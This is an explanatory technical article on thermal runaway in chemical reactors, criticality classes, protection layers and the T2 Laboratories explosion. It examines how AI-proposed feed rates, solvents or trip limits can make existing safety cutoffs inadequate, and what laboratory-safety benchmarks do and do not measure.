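# Safety cutoffs and thermal shutdown in AI-controlled chemical reactors: validating automated emergency responses

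## Runaway reactions and the protections around a reactor

A chemical reactor is a vessel in which raw materials turn into a product under controlled temperature, pressure and feed. Many industrial reactions are exothermic, meaning they give off heat, which the plant has to remove, usually with water or another coolant in a jacket around the vessel. When the reaction produces heat faster than the cooling can remove it, the mixture warms and reacts faster, which releases still more heat. Engineers call this a runaway reaction. It can boil the contents, generate gas and burst the vessel. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009) reports that 167 serious accidents with reactive chemicals killed 108 people in the United States between January 1980 and June 2001. Runaways accounted for 35 percent of the accidents.

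Plants guard against runaways with automatic cutoffs. A cutoff compares a measured value, usually temperature or pressure, with a limit. When the value crosses the limit, the cutoff shuts the feed, opens the cooling fully or adds something that halts the reaction. This action is called a trip. Engineers choose the limit and the action for a particular recipe and its settings. In some laboratories and plants, AI systems now propose those settings or write them directly to the equipment, so the recipe can change after the engineers have set the limit. Whether the cutoff still works then depends on how much heat the new recipe can release and how quickly.

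### Heat in, heat out

The cooling rate is proportional to the temperature difference between the mixture and the coolant, so it rises linearly as the mixture warms, while the reaction's heat output rises roughly exponentially. The UK Health and Safety Executive's *Chemical reaction hazards and the risk of thermal runaway* (2014) gives the rule of thumb that a reaction's rate doubles with every 10 °C rise. ESCIS's *Thermal Process Safety* (1993), a handbook from the safety commission of the Swiss chemical industry, puts the increase at two- to threefold.

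A jacket at 80 °C might hold a mixture at 100 °C while it reacts with an activation energy of 100 kJ/mol (the activation energy determines how steeply the rate climbs with temperature). If the mixture drifts up to 110 °C, the reaction produces 2.3 times as much heat. The temperature gap between the mixture and the coolant grows only from 20 to 30 degrees, so the jacket removes 1.5 times as much heat, and the mixture keeps warming. A jacket with four times the cooling surface and coolant at 95 °C would remove the same amount of heat at 100 °C. But the same drift would triple its gap, from 5 to 15 degrees, so it would remove three times as much heat and the mixture would cool back down.

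*Chemical Reaction Safety Workshop* (Salim and Sharratt, 2019) plots the general case against temperature, with heat production as a curve and heat removal as a straight line that crosses it twice. Small disturbances die away around the lower crossing, but above the upper one the reaction produces heat faster than the cooling removes it. Warmer coolant shifts the line, and fouling on the cooling surface flattens it. Either change brings the crossings closer together until they vanish, after which the cooling cannot keep up at any temperature. A reactor operating close to this condition can run away after a small change in the coolant or a little fouling.

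Larger reactors are also harder to cool, because heat production grows with the volume of the mixture and heat removal grows with the surface around it. A vessel with 1,000 times the volume of another of the same shape has a tenth of the cooling surface per litre. For this reason, the Health and Safety Executive warns companies to reconsider cooling whenever they move a process from laboratory to plant or enlarge a batch.

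### How hot, and how soon

The adiabatic temperature rise, ΔTad, is how much hotter the contents would get if all the reaction heat stayed in them. It equals the heat released per kilogram, Q, divided by the specific heat capacity, cp, which is the energy that warms one kilogram by one degree:

ΔTad = Q / cp

For a typical reaction heat of 100 kJ/kg, ESCIS calculates a temperature rise of 50 kelvin (K, the same size as a degree Celsius). A violent decomposition, in which the molecules break up, may release 2,000 kJ/kg, enough to raise the temperature by 1,000 K.

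How much of the intended reaction's heat is still to come when cooling fails depends on the way the plant feeds the reactor. In a batch process everything goes in at the start. In a semi-batch process operators add one reactant over hours, and only the part that has entered but not yet reacted can still produce heat. That fraction is the accumulation, X. Together with the process temperature, Tp, it determines the maximum temperature of the synthesis reaction, or MTSR, which the mixture reaches if cooling fails and the accumulated reactant then reacts:

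MTSR = Tp + X × ΔTad

Stoessel (2020), in *Thermal Process Safety*, works through a reaction in acetone at 40 °C with a two-hour feed. The reaction heat is 230 kJ/kg and the heat capacity is 1.7 kJ/(kg K), so the adiabatic rise is 135 K. Accumulation is highest at the end of the feed, when it reaches 30 percent of the reactant, so the MTSR is 40 + 0.3 × 135, or about 81 °C. Adding the whole feed at once would raise the accumulation to 100 percent and the MTSR to 175 °C. Silva, in *Avoiding Over-Pressurization in Synthesis Reactions*, suggests running a reaction cooler to reduce its MTSR. This helps only if the reaction still keeps up with the feed, because a colder mixture reacts more slowly and can accumulate more reactant.

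The time to maximum rate, TMRad, is the time from a given temperature to the peak of a runaway when no heat escapes:

TMRad = cp·R·T² / (q·Ea)

Here R is the gas constant, 8.314 J/(mol K), T is the temperature in kelvin, q is the heat release at that temperature in watts per kilogram, and Ea is the activation energy. If cp is 1.7 kJ/(kg K), Ea is 100 kJ/mol, and the mixture releases 10 W/kg at 100 °C (373 K), then TMRad is 1,700 × 8.314 × 373² / (10 × 100,000), or about 1,970 seconds (33 minutes). At 110 °C the heat release is 23 W/kg and TMRad is about 15 minutes. Without cooling, a mixture at 100 °C therefore spends more than half of its remaining time warming by the first ten degrees, while the temperature reading still looks nearly normal. The same mixture would have to be at about 59 °C to give people 24 hours.

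The formula is approximate because it ignores the consumption of reactant and assumes that the heat release depends only on temperature. That assumption fails for autocatalytic reactions, whose products speed them up. These reactions can proceed slowly for hours and then accelerate at constant temperature.

### The five criticality classes

Francis Stoessel, a Swiss process safety specialist, developed a scheme for using these quantities to decide on protection, partly to make safety reports easier to understand. Before 1992, Stoessel recalls, a typical report would state that a decomposition with an energy of 500 J/g releases 10 W/kg at 150 °C, which does not tell a plant manager whether the process is dangerous. Stoessel explains that these figures mean the decomposition can heat the mixture by 250 °C and will lead to a severe explosion in less than an hour.

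The method first sets aside reactions too weak to matter, with an adiabatic rise below 50 K and no build-up of pressure. Salim and Sharratt give the example of a dilute hydrogenation in water at 30 °C, which would warm by only 6 K without cooling. For all other reactions, the class depends on the order of four temperatures. The first two are the process temperature and the MTSR. The third, TD24, is the temperature at which the TMRad of the decomposition is 24 hours. Below it, people should have time to act. The fourth is the maximum temperature for technical reasons, or MTT. In an open vessel this is the boiling point, and in a closed one it is the temperature at which the pressure triggers the relief device or a protective shutdown.

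| Class | Temperatures, lowest first | If cooling fails | Emergency measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tp, MTSR, MTT, TD24 | The reaction finishes below both limits | None, provided that the hot mixture does not stand for long |
| 2 | Tp, MTSR, TD24, MTT | The reaction finishes below both limits, but a mixture left hot could decompose before it boils or vents | None, provided that the hot mixture does not stand for long |
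| 3 | Tp, MTT, MTSR, TD24 | The mixture boils or reaches its pressure limit, without decomposing | Required: for example a condenser, backup cooling or pressure relief able to handle the heat release at the MTT |
| 4 | Tp, MTT, TD24, MTSR | The mixture reaches the MTT first, and decomposes if nothing holds it there | Required, as in class 3, but sized for the heat of both reactions |
| 5 | Tp, TD24, then MTSR and MTT in either order | Decomposition starts before the mixture boils or vents | Redesign the process, or provide emergency measures such as quenching (adding a cold or reaction-stopping substance) or dumping the contents |

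The acetone process belongs to class 3 because acetone boils at 56 °C, below the MTSR of 81 °C, and decomposition becomes a concern only at 130 °C. Boiling would therefore hold the temperature at 56 °C if the condenser can handle the vapour. Stoessel calculates that the reaction would release 200 kW of heat at the boiling point, and the condenser is rated at 250 kW. The margin matters because the runaway would evaporate about 200 kg of acetone, enough to form a flammable cloud of nearly 5,900 cubic metres if it escaped. If the whole feed were added at once, the MTSR would be 175 °C and the process would be in class 4.

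Specialists differ over whether pressure relief can protect a class 5 process. Salim and Sharratt rule it out. Mašín, Ferjenčík and Šelešovský, in *Risk Analysis Based on the Criticality Classes and Their Determination*, likewise give the relief device no credit in their analysis of a phenol plant that exploded in 1982. One of Stoessel's examples suggests that it might. The process runs at 30 °C, receives its whole feed at once and has a TD24 of 90 °C. A relief valve set at 4 bar would open at 125 °C, after decomposition has begun, but one set at 0.5 bar would open at 79 °C. The lower setting reduces the MTT, which by the definitions above is enough to move the process from class 5 to class 4. The objection therefore seems to apply mainly to relief that opens late.

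The scheme also has limitations. It assumes that the reaction is the only source of heat, and Silva points out that with a fire under the reactor the MTSR is no longer the worst case. Reactions that generate gas can reach the pressure limit well below the boiling point. Mašín and colleagues find TD24 too conservative for some processes and note that it is usually extrapolated from measurements at higher temperatures.

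### Layers of protection

Inherently safer design comes first because it removes a hazard that later layers would otherwise have to guard against. The Health and Safety Executive's recommendations include semi-batch instead of batch feeding, and a heating medium that cannot get hot enough to decompose the mixture. *Criticality Classes for Physical Unit Operations* (Stoessel, Nanchen and Tran-Van, 2025) applies the second idea to a dryer. Its contents are at 50 °C and remain stable up to 110 °C, but steam could heat them to 160 °C if the heating control failed, which puts the dryer in criticality class 5. Replacing the steam with hot water lowers it to class 2 without adding an instrument. ESCIS prefers changes of this kind because they limit the consequences of a failure, whereas measures that only make an accident less likely can themselves fail or add new complications.

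The next layer is the control system, which runs the process in normal operation by adjusting valves, heating and cooling. As long as it keeps temperature and feed rate within their intended ranges, no other protection has to act. Stoessel's lecture adds mechanical limits on the feed, such as an orifice plate, which restricts the flow however far the upstream valve opens.

If the process drifts anyway, an alarm alerts an operator. For a well-designed system, the Health and Safety Executive assumes that the operator fails to take the right action one time in ten. It accepts a failure rate of one in a hundred only where a company has taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. In the 1982 phenol plant explosion, leaking steam heated a solution of cumene hydroperoxide, an unstable peroxide, from its normal 70–80 °C to 149 °C. Mašín and colleagues report that the operators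 did not notice and that the high-temperature alarm was not connected.

The next layer of protection after the operator is the safety instrumented system, a separate set of sensors, logic and valves used only to bring the process to a safe state. It carries out the trips and may also contain interlocks, which block dangerous commands from a person or the control system, for instance by keeping the feed shut while the stirrer is off. The Health and Safety Executive considers that trips should not normally reset themselves. Engineers specify the required reliability of each safety function as a safety integrity level, from SIL 1 to SIL 4.

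If the trip fails or comes too late, a relief valve or a rupture disc (a plate that bursts at a set pressure) vents the reactor. The last layer is containment, which can be a vessel strong enough for the highest pressure the runaway can produce, or catch tanks and scrubbers for whatever leaves through the vent. Plants rarely rely on relief and containment alone. Both act only after a runaway has started, so their designers need data on the reaction under runaway conditions.

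### Why the control and safety systems stay apart

A demand is an occasion on which a safety function is needed, and control systems cause many of them. According to the Health and Safety Executive's *Functional safety*, companies normally design these systems for flexibility and maximum production rather than to prevent accidents, and their failure often leads to accidents. If the control system and the trip share a temperature sensor that reads twenty degrees low, that single fault can both cause an emergency, because the control system keeps heating the reactor, and prevent the trip from activating when it should.

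For this reason, the Health and Safety Executive wants any control system whose failure can require the safety system to act to be separate from and independent of that safety system. It also allows companies to claim no better than one failure in 100,000 hours, or roughly eleven years, for an ordinary control system. Software that sends settings to the control system, including an AI system, belongs with the control system, outside the safety system.

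Separation applies to logic, valves, cable routes, power supplies and maintenance procedures as well as sensors. The Health and Safety Executive allows interfaces and shared utilities if the designers define how they achieve independence and consider faults that could affect both systems at once. Utilities are a particular concern. A valve that closes when it loses power can do so without any supply from the plant, but emergency cooling needs water and perhaps electricity, and the loss of one of these may be what caused the emergency.

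### T2 Laboratories, 2007

T2 Laboratories, a twelve-person company in Jacksonville, Florida, made a gasoline additive in a 2,450-gallon (9,300-litre) batch reactor. On December 19, 2007, the reaction in its 175th batch ran away and the reactor exploded. The explosion killed four employees, one of them a co-owner, and injured 32 people, 28 of them members of the public at surrounding businesses. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board estimated that the blast was equivalent to 1,400 pounds of TNT.

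The accident happened in the first step of the recipe, in which molten sodium reacts with an organic compound in a solvent called diglyme. The procedure was to heat the mixture to about 149 °C, melting the sodium at about 99 °C along the way, then switch off the heating and let the reaction raise the temperature further. At about 182 °C the operator started the control system's cooling program, which injected water into the jacket, where it boiled off as steam. This time the temperature kept climbing. At 1:23 pm the operator had a colleague telephone the owners about a cooling problem, and ten minutes later the reactor burst.

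Insufficient cooling was the only cause the Board found credible, though it did not identify which part failed. The jacket drew city water through a single control valve, and the operator had no emergency supply available. A stuck valve, a blocked pipe, a loss of compressed air or a wrong temperature reading would have been enough to cause the cooling failure. T2 ran its cooling components until they broke, and the drain valve had already failed during operation at least once. The operating procedures in use in 2007 lacked the instructions for a loss of cooling that earlier versions had included. The Board found no evidence of a control system malfunction or operator error.

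Besides the failed cooling, a second reaction helps explain the violence of the explosion. When the Board had the recipe tested in sealed cells, the sodium and the diglyme began reacting with each other above about 199 °C, only 17 degrees above the temperature at which cooling normally began. Pressure in the cells rose at about 2,200 bar per minute and temperature at 1,300 °C per minute, and the cells burst. The owners probably did not know about this reaction. One of them, a chemist, had run about 110 test batches in a one-litre reactor and reported never exceeding 193 °C, six degrees below that threshold. The small reactor also needed no cooling, so it was a poor guide to the production vessel's cooling needs. If the production vessel had the same proportions, it had about one twenty-first of the small reactor's cooling surface per litre.

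Warning signs had appeared in three of the first ten production batches, which heated up unexpectedly. T2 changed the recipe each time without isolating the cause. A design consultant had identified the need for a hazard and operability study, a structured search for what can go wrong, but the Board found no sign that T2 carried one out. In 2005 T2 enlarged its batches by a third, with no record of further analysis.

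The last defence was a 4-inch rupture disc set to burst at 400 psi (28 bar). T2 had sized it for the hydrogen the process gives off in normal operation. The Board concluded that once the second reaction had begun, a relief device of any size at that setting was unlikely to save the reactor. The same disc set at 75 psi (5 bar) would probably have burst during the first reaction, and the boiling liquid would have carried heat and reactants out of the vessel before the second could start. Prach and Zhao put the process in class 5 in *Review on hazard classification methodology*, a student report from Purdue University. Their TD24 of 380 °F (193 °C) does not come from the Board's findings and looks like an estimate, but the class is plausible given how late the disc was set to open.

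## How AI-suggested settings reach a reactor and can invalidate its cutoff

A recipe change can make a cutoff inadequate, whether it comes from an owner enlarging the batches, as at T2, or an AI system shortening the feed. AI systems make such changes quicker to propose, and in some installations a change can take effect before anyone has looked at it. A model-suggested parameter is any setting that an AI system proposes or writes, such as a temperature, a feed rate or a trip limit.

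### Four routes to the equipment

The term "AI system" covers very different kinds of software. Kumar, Kumar and Lagun (2026), in *Large language models transform organic synthesis from reaction prediction to automation*, separate models trained on chemical reactions from language models adapted to chemistry, agents that call other software, and complete systems that include robots. They argue that results should be credited to the whole system. If an optimiser picks the experiments and ordinary software runs the hardware, a good yield is little evidence of how well the language model itself performs. For safety, the useful distinctions are how a setting gets from the model to the equipment and whether a person approves it on the way. The loop is closed when no one approves the setting and the plant's response feeds back into the model's next output.

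In the first route, the AI advises an operator. *When the Plant Thinks Ahead* (November 2026), an article in the German chemical company Evonik's magazine, describes a system called COMPAS that its subsidiary Evonik Oxeno uses at Marl in Germany and Antwerp in Belgium. Engineers simulated more than a million operating scenarios and trained models to reproduce the results in fractions of a second. Operators see the recommendations on a dashboard and make the final decision, an open-loop arrangement. The company says steam consumption has fallen by about 6 percent and carbon dioxide emissions by more than 8.8 percent.

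Evonik's example is the separation of 1-butene from similar hydrocarbons, which is not a reaction that could run away. The savings come from running closer to the product specification, which narrows a margin that protects product quality. On an exothermic reaction, a system with the same goal could make savings by speeding up a slow feed or concentrating a dilute mixture, but the slow feed or dilution may be what keeps the reaction safe.

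On the second route, an optimiser writes setpoints, which are targets for the control system to hold, such as 80 °C in the vessel or 200 kg of feed an hour. The optimiser calculates new setpoints every few minutes, or once per batch, and the control system moves the valves to reach them. Engineers can restrict each setpoint to a permitted range, but separate ranges do not rule out bad combinations, such as the lowest permitted temperature with the fastest permitted feed.

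Honeywell's system for the petrochemical company Borouge International may be an example of AI-suggested settings reaching a reactor. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026) carries the companies' June 11 statement about a live proof of concept at Ruwais in Abu Dhabi. Honeywell says the platform makes "recommendations and automated decisions" and acts on the operator's behalf to resolve anomalies. Only automated decisions close the control loop, and it is unclear from this wording how far the Ruwais trial relied on them rather than on recommendations. It is also unclear whether a hazardous reaction was involved. Borouge makes polyethylene and polypropylene, and both polymerisations release a great deal of heat, but the companies describe a demonstration in the control room of a large complex, not on a particular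 reactor. They have a commercial interest in the system's success and describe its efficiency gains only as potential. Honeywell also expects the system to let less experienced operators run a plant as a veteran would. If so, the people supervising it may be less able to recognise an unsuitable setting.

The third route is a learned controller, which moves the valves itself, so an operator has no new setpoint to check before a valve moves. It is typically a neural network trained in simulation to turn sensor readings into valve positions. The Japanese automation company Yokogawa has tried one on a distillation column. In a reactor, reactant gives off no heat until it reacts, so a controller can hold the temperature steady while unreacted material builds up, and a temperature trip will not respond.

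The fourth route starts with a language-model agent that writes a laboratory procedure for robots to carry out. An early example was Coscientist, which combined GPT-4 with literature search, code execution and laboratory automation (*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, 2026). *From Prompts to Protocols* (Angelopoulos, Cahoon and Alterovitz, 2026) describes an agent that can create, run and monitor both single protocols and closed-loop series of experiments. In tests in three simulated laboratories, it produced a successful protocol at the first attempt 97 percent of the time. No real mixture could overheat in these tests, and success in generating a protocol is not evidence that a reactor could remove the heat of the reaction.

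AutoLabs, from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in the United States, has run on real equipment. *Inside AutoLabs* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that it turns a scientist's request into instructions for a robotic workstation. The researchers tested it on five experiments, from a simple naphthalene calibration sample to a timed esterification across several plates. With the final version of AutoLabs, the instructions for the first four experiments loaded onto the hardware every time, but the robot fully executed only two of the five. A person reviews the instructions before execution, so the loop is not fully closed. The experiments used small samples, not a production reactor that holds a large amount of heat.

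Human review improved the results, but an expert systems engineer still missed omitted stirring commands and an unintended delay that disabled a timed experiment. A missing stirring command may only spoil the result in a small sample, but in a semi-batch reactor it can let the added reactant collect unmixed and then react all at once when someone starts the stirrer. AutoLabs also checks its own instructions. Rock-Torcivia's list of these checks includes units, timing, transfers between plates and solvent specifications, but not heat release. Having a person in the loop helps only if that person knows what to look for, since non-experts who answered the system's clarifying questions got less accurate results than the system did on its own judgement.

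### When a model proposes the trip limit

On all four routes, the model changes the process but not the safety instrumented system. A model that proposes the trip limit changes the protection itself, and it can do so without a connection to the plant. For example, an engineer might ask a language model to draft the hazard assessment for a new recipe, accept the trip limit in the draft and enter it by hand.

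In *Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors*, Chambers, Anderson and colleagues (2025) collected 247 uses of AI in 14 sectors for the Health and Safety Executive. About 150 came from an anonymous survey between August and November 2024, and the rest from the regulator's own staff. They found that companies already widely use language models and other generative tools to support risk assessments. Trip limits often originate in such assessments. One respondent used GPT-4 to write safety documents and estimated its accuracy at above 90 percent. Managers at that company reviewed every document, and the company did not use the model in high-risk operations. The survey identified several risks, including over-reliance on AI, loss of workforce skills and AI errors in safety assessments.

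The survey covers open and closed loops, and its categories include both decision support and autonomous control. As examples of equipment and process control, Chambers and colleagues highlight autonomous vehicles and robotics, not chemical reactors. They recruited respondents mainly through LinkedIn and asked for free-text answers, so the total cannot show how common any use is, or how many hazardous reactions an AI system controls. The answers also date from 2024, which is a long time ago in this field.

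### A faster feed and the same trip

Suppose a semi-batch process runs at 80 °C with an adiabatic temperature rise of 150 K, and the mixture decomposes quickly above 120 °C. The plant adds one reactant over nine hours, slowly enough that accumulation never exceeds 10 percent. If the cooling fails, the MTSR is 80 + 0.10 × 150, or 95 °C. A trip that closes the feed valve at 90 °C is adequate, because the reactant left in the vessel can warm the mixture by only a few more degrees.

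An AI system asked to shorten the batch now proposes a two-hour feed. If the cooling is sufficient, the vessel stays at 80 °C and the product may well be the same. But the reaction no longer consumes the reactant as fast as it is fed, so accumulation reaches 40 percent and the MTSR becomes 80 + 0.40 × 150 = 140 °C.

A simple model shows where the two accumulation figures could come from. If the reaction consumes the waiting reactant at a rate proportional to the amount present, and the plant feeds at a constant rate for a time t, the accumulation at the end of the feed is

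X = (1 − e^(−kt)) / (kt)

Here k is the rate constant, 1.11 per hour at 80 °C in this example. Shortening the feed from nine hours to two lowers kt from 10 to 2.2 and raises X from 10 percent to 40 percent.

If the cooling fails just as the two-hour feed ends, the mixture at first warms by about 1.1 °C a minute and reaches 90 °C after roughly seven minutes. The sensor reads correctly and the feed valve closes, so an inspector testing the trip would find no fault, but the reactant is already in the vessel. With a reaction rate that doubles every 10 °C, the mixture passes 120 °C about nine minutes after the trip. The intended reaction could still add 20 °C, on top of the heat from the decomposition. After the same failure at the end of the nine-hour feed, the mixture would take about 40 minutes to reach 90 °C and would level off at 95 °C.

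Lowering the trip limit to 85 °C would trigger the cutoff a few minutes earlier, but the reactant already in the vessel could still heat it to 140 °C. If the cooling failed halfway through the feed, closing the valve would at least keep out the remainder. For a feed cutoff to be enough at every stage, accumulation has to stay below (120 − 80) / 150, or 27 percent, which in this model means spreading the feed over at least 3.3 hours. The plant therefore needs a limit on the feed rate, or an emergency action that does more than close the feed.

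With the faster feed, the reaction also releases heat four times as fast at the end of the feed as in the original recipe. A partly blocked cooling jacket that used to remove enough heat may no longer do so, and the cutoff will probably have to act more often. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposal for safety controls in self-driving laboratories, includes a related case in which an AI system proposes a catalyst addition that would release heat faster than the reactor can remove it, and the proposed addition is replaced with a slow one.

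Temperature changes can be just as misleading. The table shows the same model applied to two more proposals, again assuming the rate doubles every 10 °C.

| Recipe | Process temperature | Feed time | Accumulation at end of feed | MTSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80 °C | 9 hours | 10% | 95 °C |
| Faster feed | 80 °C | 2 hours | 40% | 140 °C |
| Cooler reaction | 50 °C | 9 hours | 57% | 136 °C |
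| Faster feed, hotter reaction | 100 °C | 2 hours | 11% | 117 °C |

An optimiser might choose the cooler reaction to reduce by-products, but its MTSR is 41 degrees higher than that of the original recipe, because the reaction is eight times slower and more than half of the reactant has not reacted when the feed ends. A reviewer who looks only at the temperature would mistake it for the cautious choice. After a cooling failure, the mixture would warm by only about 12 °C an hour at first, which gives people longer to notice. But the trip at 90 °C is now 40 degrees above the process temperature, and the feed may have ended long before the mixture reaches it.

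The hotter reaction has a lower MTSR than the faster feed alone because it nearly keeps up with the feed, even though it looks riskier. It cannot run with a trip at 90 °C, so a model proposing this recipe would also have to propose a higher limit, say 110 °C. Both proposals are defensible on paper because 117 °C is below 120 °C, but the three-degree margin disappears if the true adiabatic rise is 180 K instead of 150 K. Every batch would also run 20 degrees closer to decomposition, which may already be significant at 100 °C.

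### Solvents, copied limits and shared errors

Solvent absorbs heat, so using less of it increases the adiabatic temperature rise. Doubling the concentration in the original recipe would increase the rise from 150 K to roughly 300 K. An accumulation of 10 percent would then give an MTSR of 110 °C instead of 95 °C, and the maximum accumulation that a feed cutoff could tolerate would fall from 27 to 13 percent. Replacing water with an organic solvent can have a similar effect, because many organic solvents have about half the heat capacity of water.

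A new solvent can also prevent the trip from acting. Acetonitrile boils at 82 °C, below the 90 °C limit. If the cooling failed in a vessel open to a condenser, an acetonitrile-based mixture would soon start to boil and would stay near that temperature, so the feed valve would remain open while the condenser removed the heat. If the condenser could not keep up, flammable vapour would escape, and the remaining mixture would become more concentrated and could get hotter.

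AI systems already help to choose solvents. Kumar and colleagues describe Chemma, a language model trained on 1.28 million questions and answers about reactions. In a human-AI collaboration, it helped to find a suitable ligand (a molecule that tunes the catalyst) and solvent for a new coupling reaction within 15 experiments, with a yield of 67 percent. The solvent's boiling point and heat capacity may make little difference to safety at laboratory scale, but they matter much more if a company uses the recipe in a large reactor.

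Copying a trip limit from another recipe is an older mistake that people also make. Suppose a second product runs at 60 °C and decomposes quickly above 95 °C. A limit of 90 °C copied from the first recipe would leave a margin of five degrees, and at 90 °C the reaction would be running at up to eight times its normal rate. A language model that drafts a recipe from a similar one could easily copy the old limit, especially if the file does not record how that limit was chosen.

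Plants that make several products can store a trip limit for each recipe, but the safety instrumented system then needs an input that identifies the running recipe. If that input comes from the control system, software that can select the recipe can also select the trip limit, and the two systems are no longer fully independent. A single fixed limit avoids this dependence, but it has to suit the most sensitive recipe, so it may cause needless trips in the others or be too low for a hotter recipe to run.

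An error that affects both the recipe and the trip is harder to detect. Suppose a model underestimates the adiabatic rise in the example as 60 K. It calculates an MTSR of 80 + 0.40 × 60, or 104 °C, for the two-hour feed. The same calculation supports both the faster feed and the existing trip at 90 °C. A reviewer who checks one against the other finds that they agree, but the true MTSR is 140 °C. Separate sensors, logic and valves do not protect against this error, because they work as specified and the specification is wrong. The T2 accident involved a similar error without any AI, since neither the cooling procedure nor the rupture disc allowed for the second reaction.

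A model can make such an error even if its other chemical predictions are accurate. ReactionT5, a model trained on reaction data, predicted the correct product in 97.5 percent of cases in its developers' tests, and its yield predictions were also close, but neither result concerns heat. Kumar and colleagues add that strong results on past reactions do not establish that a model can handle new classes of reaction or altered conditions, and those are the cases where people are most likely to want its help. A second AI system working from the same data could repeat the mistake, but measuring the heat of the actual recipe in a calorimeter would reveal it.

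### What laboratory safety benchmarks measure

*LabSafety Bench* (2024) tests how much language models know about laboratory hazards, using 765 multiple-choice questions as well as open-ended tasks. In one of its scenarios, a technician mixes chemicals that give off toxic gases near a stack of cardboard boxes. The sample AI answer names a chemical spill and an obstructed exit but omits the toxic gas. Of the 19 models in the June 2025 revision of the results, the best answered 86.55 percent of the text-only multiple-choice questions correctly, and none exceeded 70 percent at identifying hazards. These models are from the generation of GPT-4o, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, so the scores are a poor guide to what models can do at the end of 2026.

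*LabOPBench* (2026), a different benchmark, tested eight newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They scored between 23 and 51 percent on experiment safety, with GPT-5.5 the highest, and between 22 and 48 percent on monitoring an experiment, with Claude Opus 4.7 the highest. Claude Opus 4.7 scored about 86 percent on experiment notes, so the weak safety and monitoring results did not reflect a general weakness at laboratory tasks. However, the safety and monitoring categories contain only 21 and 16 questions, so small differences between models mean little, and stronger models have since appeared.

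*Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment* (2026) comes somewhat closer to plant operation by testing models on sensor readings. It gave 60 scenarios to five older models, including ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models were nearly perfect when a single sensor exceeded its limit, but none gave a precautionary warning when several sensors were elevated and each remained below its limit. A reactor can be in this state before a trip, with the temperature at 86 °C, the pressure slightly up and the cooling valve wide open. An additional monitor would be most useful for catching this pattern, because an ordinary cutoff already checks whether a single reading exceeds its limit.

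Even a perfect score on such questions would leave much of live control untested. The questions normally supply the relevant facts, but in a running reactor someone has to calculate or measure accumulation because the temperature display does not show it. Because one answer does not affect the next question, the test also does not show how a model handles conditions changed by its own earlier actions. An average score gives every mistake the same weight, although misjudging one fast feed could matter more than many errors about labels and gloves. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* reports that a 2025 *Nature Communications* study covering experimental design, operation and analysis found that answering questions well did not reliably translate into laboratory competence. *BEAKER* (2026), a benchmark for models meant to run self-driving chemical laboratories, comes with a warning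 against using it to certify a model for autonomous deployment.

Separate safety mechanisms around a model seem necessary even if the model answers every safety question correctly. It could still receive a wrong heat capacity or a reading from a faulty sensor, and the feed rate it then calculated would be wrong. *Safe-SDL* instead justifies these mechanisms by citing poor benchmark results, and suggests that they would be unnecessary if models reliably made safe decisions.

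## Detecting a runaway and triggering the cutoff

In the two-hour feed example, the mixture passed 120 °C about nine minutes after it reached the trip limit of 90 °C. That calculation assumed that the safety system responds as soon as the mixture reaches the limit. In practice, it takes time to turn the probe's signal into a trip decision, and this delay reduces the nine minutes available for the response.

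### From the probe to the trip decision

A temperature probe usually sits in a thermowell, a closed metal tube that protects it from the mixture. The reading lags because heat must first pass through the tube wall. Engineers express this lag as a time constant, the time the reading takes to cover 63 percent of a sudden change. If the temperature rises steadily, the reading trails it by about one time constant. In the example, the mixture is warming by 1.9 °C a minute when it reaches 90 °C, so a sensor with a one-minute time constant shows about 88 °C. Product that sticks to the thermowell makes the lag longer.

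A filter then smooths out electrical noise, which adds a second, shorter lag of perhaps 20 seconds. The safety logic reads its inputs in cycles called scans, which normally take less than a second. Some systems also wait for confirmation, so that a single false spike does not cause a trip. In *A benchmark of industrial polymerization process for thermal runaway process monitoring*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) took a reading every ten seconds in their simulated reactor and required four in a row above the limit, which adds 30 seconds.

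With these figures, the decision comes about 110 seconds late. By then the mixture is at nearly 94 °C, and seven of the nine minutes remain for the emergency action. Lowering the limit from 90 to 87 °C would make up for the whole delay. The second reaction at T2 Laboratories heated the test cells by about 22 °C a second, which is too fast for such an adjustment to help, so a cutoff has to act before a reaction like that begins.

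### What each trigger measures

A fixed limit on temperature or pressure is the simplest trigger, and a technician can test it by feeding in a false signal. A temperature limit responds late when the process runs far below it, or when the heat boils off solvent instead of warming the mixture. A pressure limit responds to boiling in a closed vessel and to reactions that generate gas, but it may respond late to a mixture that heats up without producing much vapour.

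A 1990 accident at Shell's Stanlow site in England shows the value of measuring both temperature and pressure. Operators adjusted the reactor's jacket as a batch kept heating beyond 165 °C, but their screen did not show the pressure. According to the Health and Safety Executive's *Explosion and fire at Shell, Stanlow. 20th March 1990*, the relief valves had lifted by the time anything alerted the operators to the pressure rise. The reactor burst and threw fragments more than 500 metres. Six employees were injured, one of whom later died.

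A rate-of-rise trigger acts when the temperature climbs faster than a set number of degrees per minute, however far it is from the limit. An online heat balance estimates how much unreacted material is in the vessel. The table shows these triggers applied to two of the recipes from the previous section, assuming no measurement delays and a cooling failure at the end of the feed.

| Trigger | Two-hour feed at 80 °C | Nine-hour feed at 50 °C |
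|---|---|---|
| Temperature above 90 °C | 7 minutes after the cooling fails | 81 minutes after the cooling fails |
| Rise faster than 1 °C a minute | As soon as the cooling fails | 72 minutes after the cooling fails |
| Accumulation high enough for an MTSR of 120 °C | 48 minutes into the feed | 6.3 hours into the feed |

The rate trigger trips seven to nine minutes earlier than the fixed limit. It is still slow on the cooler recipe, which warms gradually at first. It also trips whenever operators deliberately heat a batch faster than 1 °C a minute, so they have to switch it off during heating or combine it with another measurement.

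The heat balance can trigger the cutoff before the cooling fails, while the temperature is steady and the other two triggers have nothing to detect. It adds the heat removed by the coolant to the heat that warms the mixture, and corrects for cold feed and heat losses. Dividing the total by the reaction heat per kilogram of reactant gives the amount that has reacted. Subtracting this from the amount fed gives the accumulation, which is the reactant still unreacted. *Safe Operation of Semi‐Batch Reactors by Supervising the Accumulation of Reactants*, which draws on experience with a production plant, describes a system that uses the accumulation to decide when to close the feed, so that temperature and pressure stay within their limits even if the cooling or the stirrer then fails.

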